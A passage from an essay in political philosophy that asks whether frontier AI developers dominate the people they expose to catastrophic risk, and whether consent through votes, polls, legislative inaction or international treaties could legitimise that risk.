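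Douglas and colleagues think that a developer's responsibilities can keep dependence from turning into domination, because the developer must reduce the risks and account for its decisions, and others may blame it if it fails. But by the definition of domination they adopt, whether a developer dominates others depends on whether effective rules constrain it. A kind master may also recognise duties to his slave, but the slave is no freer unless somebody can enforce them. Similarly, a developer's promise to test its models does little to limit its power if it can rewrite the promise whenever a rival gets ahead.

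### Why nobody can ask everyone

The most obvious way to end the domination would be to ask people's permission. A surgeon explains the dangers of an operation, and the patient can refuse it. This works because one patient's refusal doesn't prevent the surgeon from operating on others. An AI developer cannot exempt anyone from the risk of a worldwide catastrophe, so it can respect one person's refusal only by stopping the work.

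Somebody would certainly refuse. Even if only one person in a million said no, about 8,200 people would refuse, and Hansson's society of stalemates would follow. Yet if people have no veto, Hansson thinks the procedure should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", as Häggström points out.

Making consent informed would be just as difficult. Researchers' estimates of the risk differ so widely that a developer could not come close to a surgeon's confidence in telling people what they were agreeing to. More than a billion of the people exposed are young children, who cannot consent to such a risk.

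Häggström thinks developers need democratic consent from the population as a whole. That would require elections in which the risk from AI was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. In August 2025 he wrote that neither condition was met.

A vote of this kind would also have to be on a specific question, such as whether companies may let AI systems design their successors before independent inspectors have approved the work. A vote on "Do you support AI?" would not authorise anything in particular. Voters would need to be able to say no, and companies would have to obey. Since models and the evidence about them change quickly, a vote in 2026 could hardly cover whatever a company wanted to train in 2030.

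*Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* accepts that people can be said to have consented to a systemic risk if the risk is well understood and their society is fully just. The risks of frontier AI are not well understood, and the societies around it are not fully just. Where harm would be irreversible, compensating people afterwards cannot work, and the article concludes that people have a collective responsibility to regulate the risk fairly in advance.

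Even an ideal vote would not amount to everyone's consent. If 70 percent of people vote to go ahead, the other 30 percent have still refused. But they have had an equal part in a decision that somebody had to make for everyone, which is all the equal-influence condition requires. They keep their other claims, so a majority could not vote to take all the benefits and leave the minority with only the risk.

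### What opinion polls can show

In the CBS News poll, most Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped. When Anthropic sold its shares, ABC News described growing public unease about AI's risks.

When most people tell pollsters that AI should slow down, they are not refusing consent, just as they would not be giving it if they said AI should go faster. People answer in a few seconds, often without having thought about the subject, and they know their answers won't decide anything. Someone who says AI should slow down might want a ten-year pause or slightly more testing. She might also change her mind if she learned that a slowdown would delay a treatment her father needs. A voter in a referendum can make the same mistakes, but the campaign has given her a chance to hear both sides, and she knows that the result will count.

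The polls are still evidence that people have not tacitly accepted the risk. A company could argue that they have, since over a billion people use AI and few of them protest, but that is hard to believe of a country where most people want AI development slowed.

### Whether governments have already decided

A developer can reply that people in a democracy already have a say. Their representatives could pass a law against dangerous training runs, and not passing one is also a decision. On this view, a company that obeys the law has all the permission it needs, and following opinion polls instead would be undemocratic.

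This is partly true. American voters can change the rules, which puts some check on a company's power. Ortutay reports that before Anthropic sold its shares, some investors worried that a Democratic-led Congress might crack down on the industry.

How strongly a legislature's inaction counts as permission depends on why it did not act. If it held hearings, debated a bill to license large training runs and voted the bill down, a developer could fairly say that the public's representatives had considered the risk. The developer's claim to permission would be much weaker if the bill never reached a vote, or if the developer had paid lobbyists to stop it. Inaction is also weak permission when a technology changes faster than legislators can learn about it.

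Even when a risk is explicitly permitted, the people exposed to it may have no influence over the decision. Companies tested self-driving cars in Arizona legally. According to Maheshwari and Nyholm, they had moved there from states such as California to avoid stricter safety rules, and nothing required Arizona to consult the residents. The parents in Chandler could vote in state elections, but the state's interest in attracting the industry counted for more than their interests.

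The developer's reply fails for most of the people the developer endangers. Only about 4 percent of the world's population lives in the United States, where the leading companies are based. A Kenyan who would die in the same catastrophe as a Californian cannot vote for Congress, and her own government could not protect her from an American model by banning it in Kenya. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues more generally that states struggle to hold multinational technology companies to account, and that without supranational institutions, domestic institutions will be "largely impotent" against the worst violations.

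A treaty could give people outside the United States some influence through their own governments, though not all of those governments answer to their citizens. It would also need a rule for allocating votes. If each country had one vote, a citizen of Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, would have over 100,000 times as much influence as a citizen of India. If votes depended on population, India and China would together have more than a third of them. The equal-influence condition favours allocating votes by population, but the United States would be unlikely to sign a treaty that gave it 4 percent of the votes on what its own companies may build. A weaker treaty could give every country's inspectors access to the developers' safety tests, and let a group of governments delay a training run while they examined the results.
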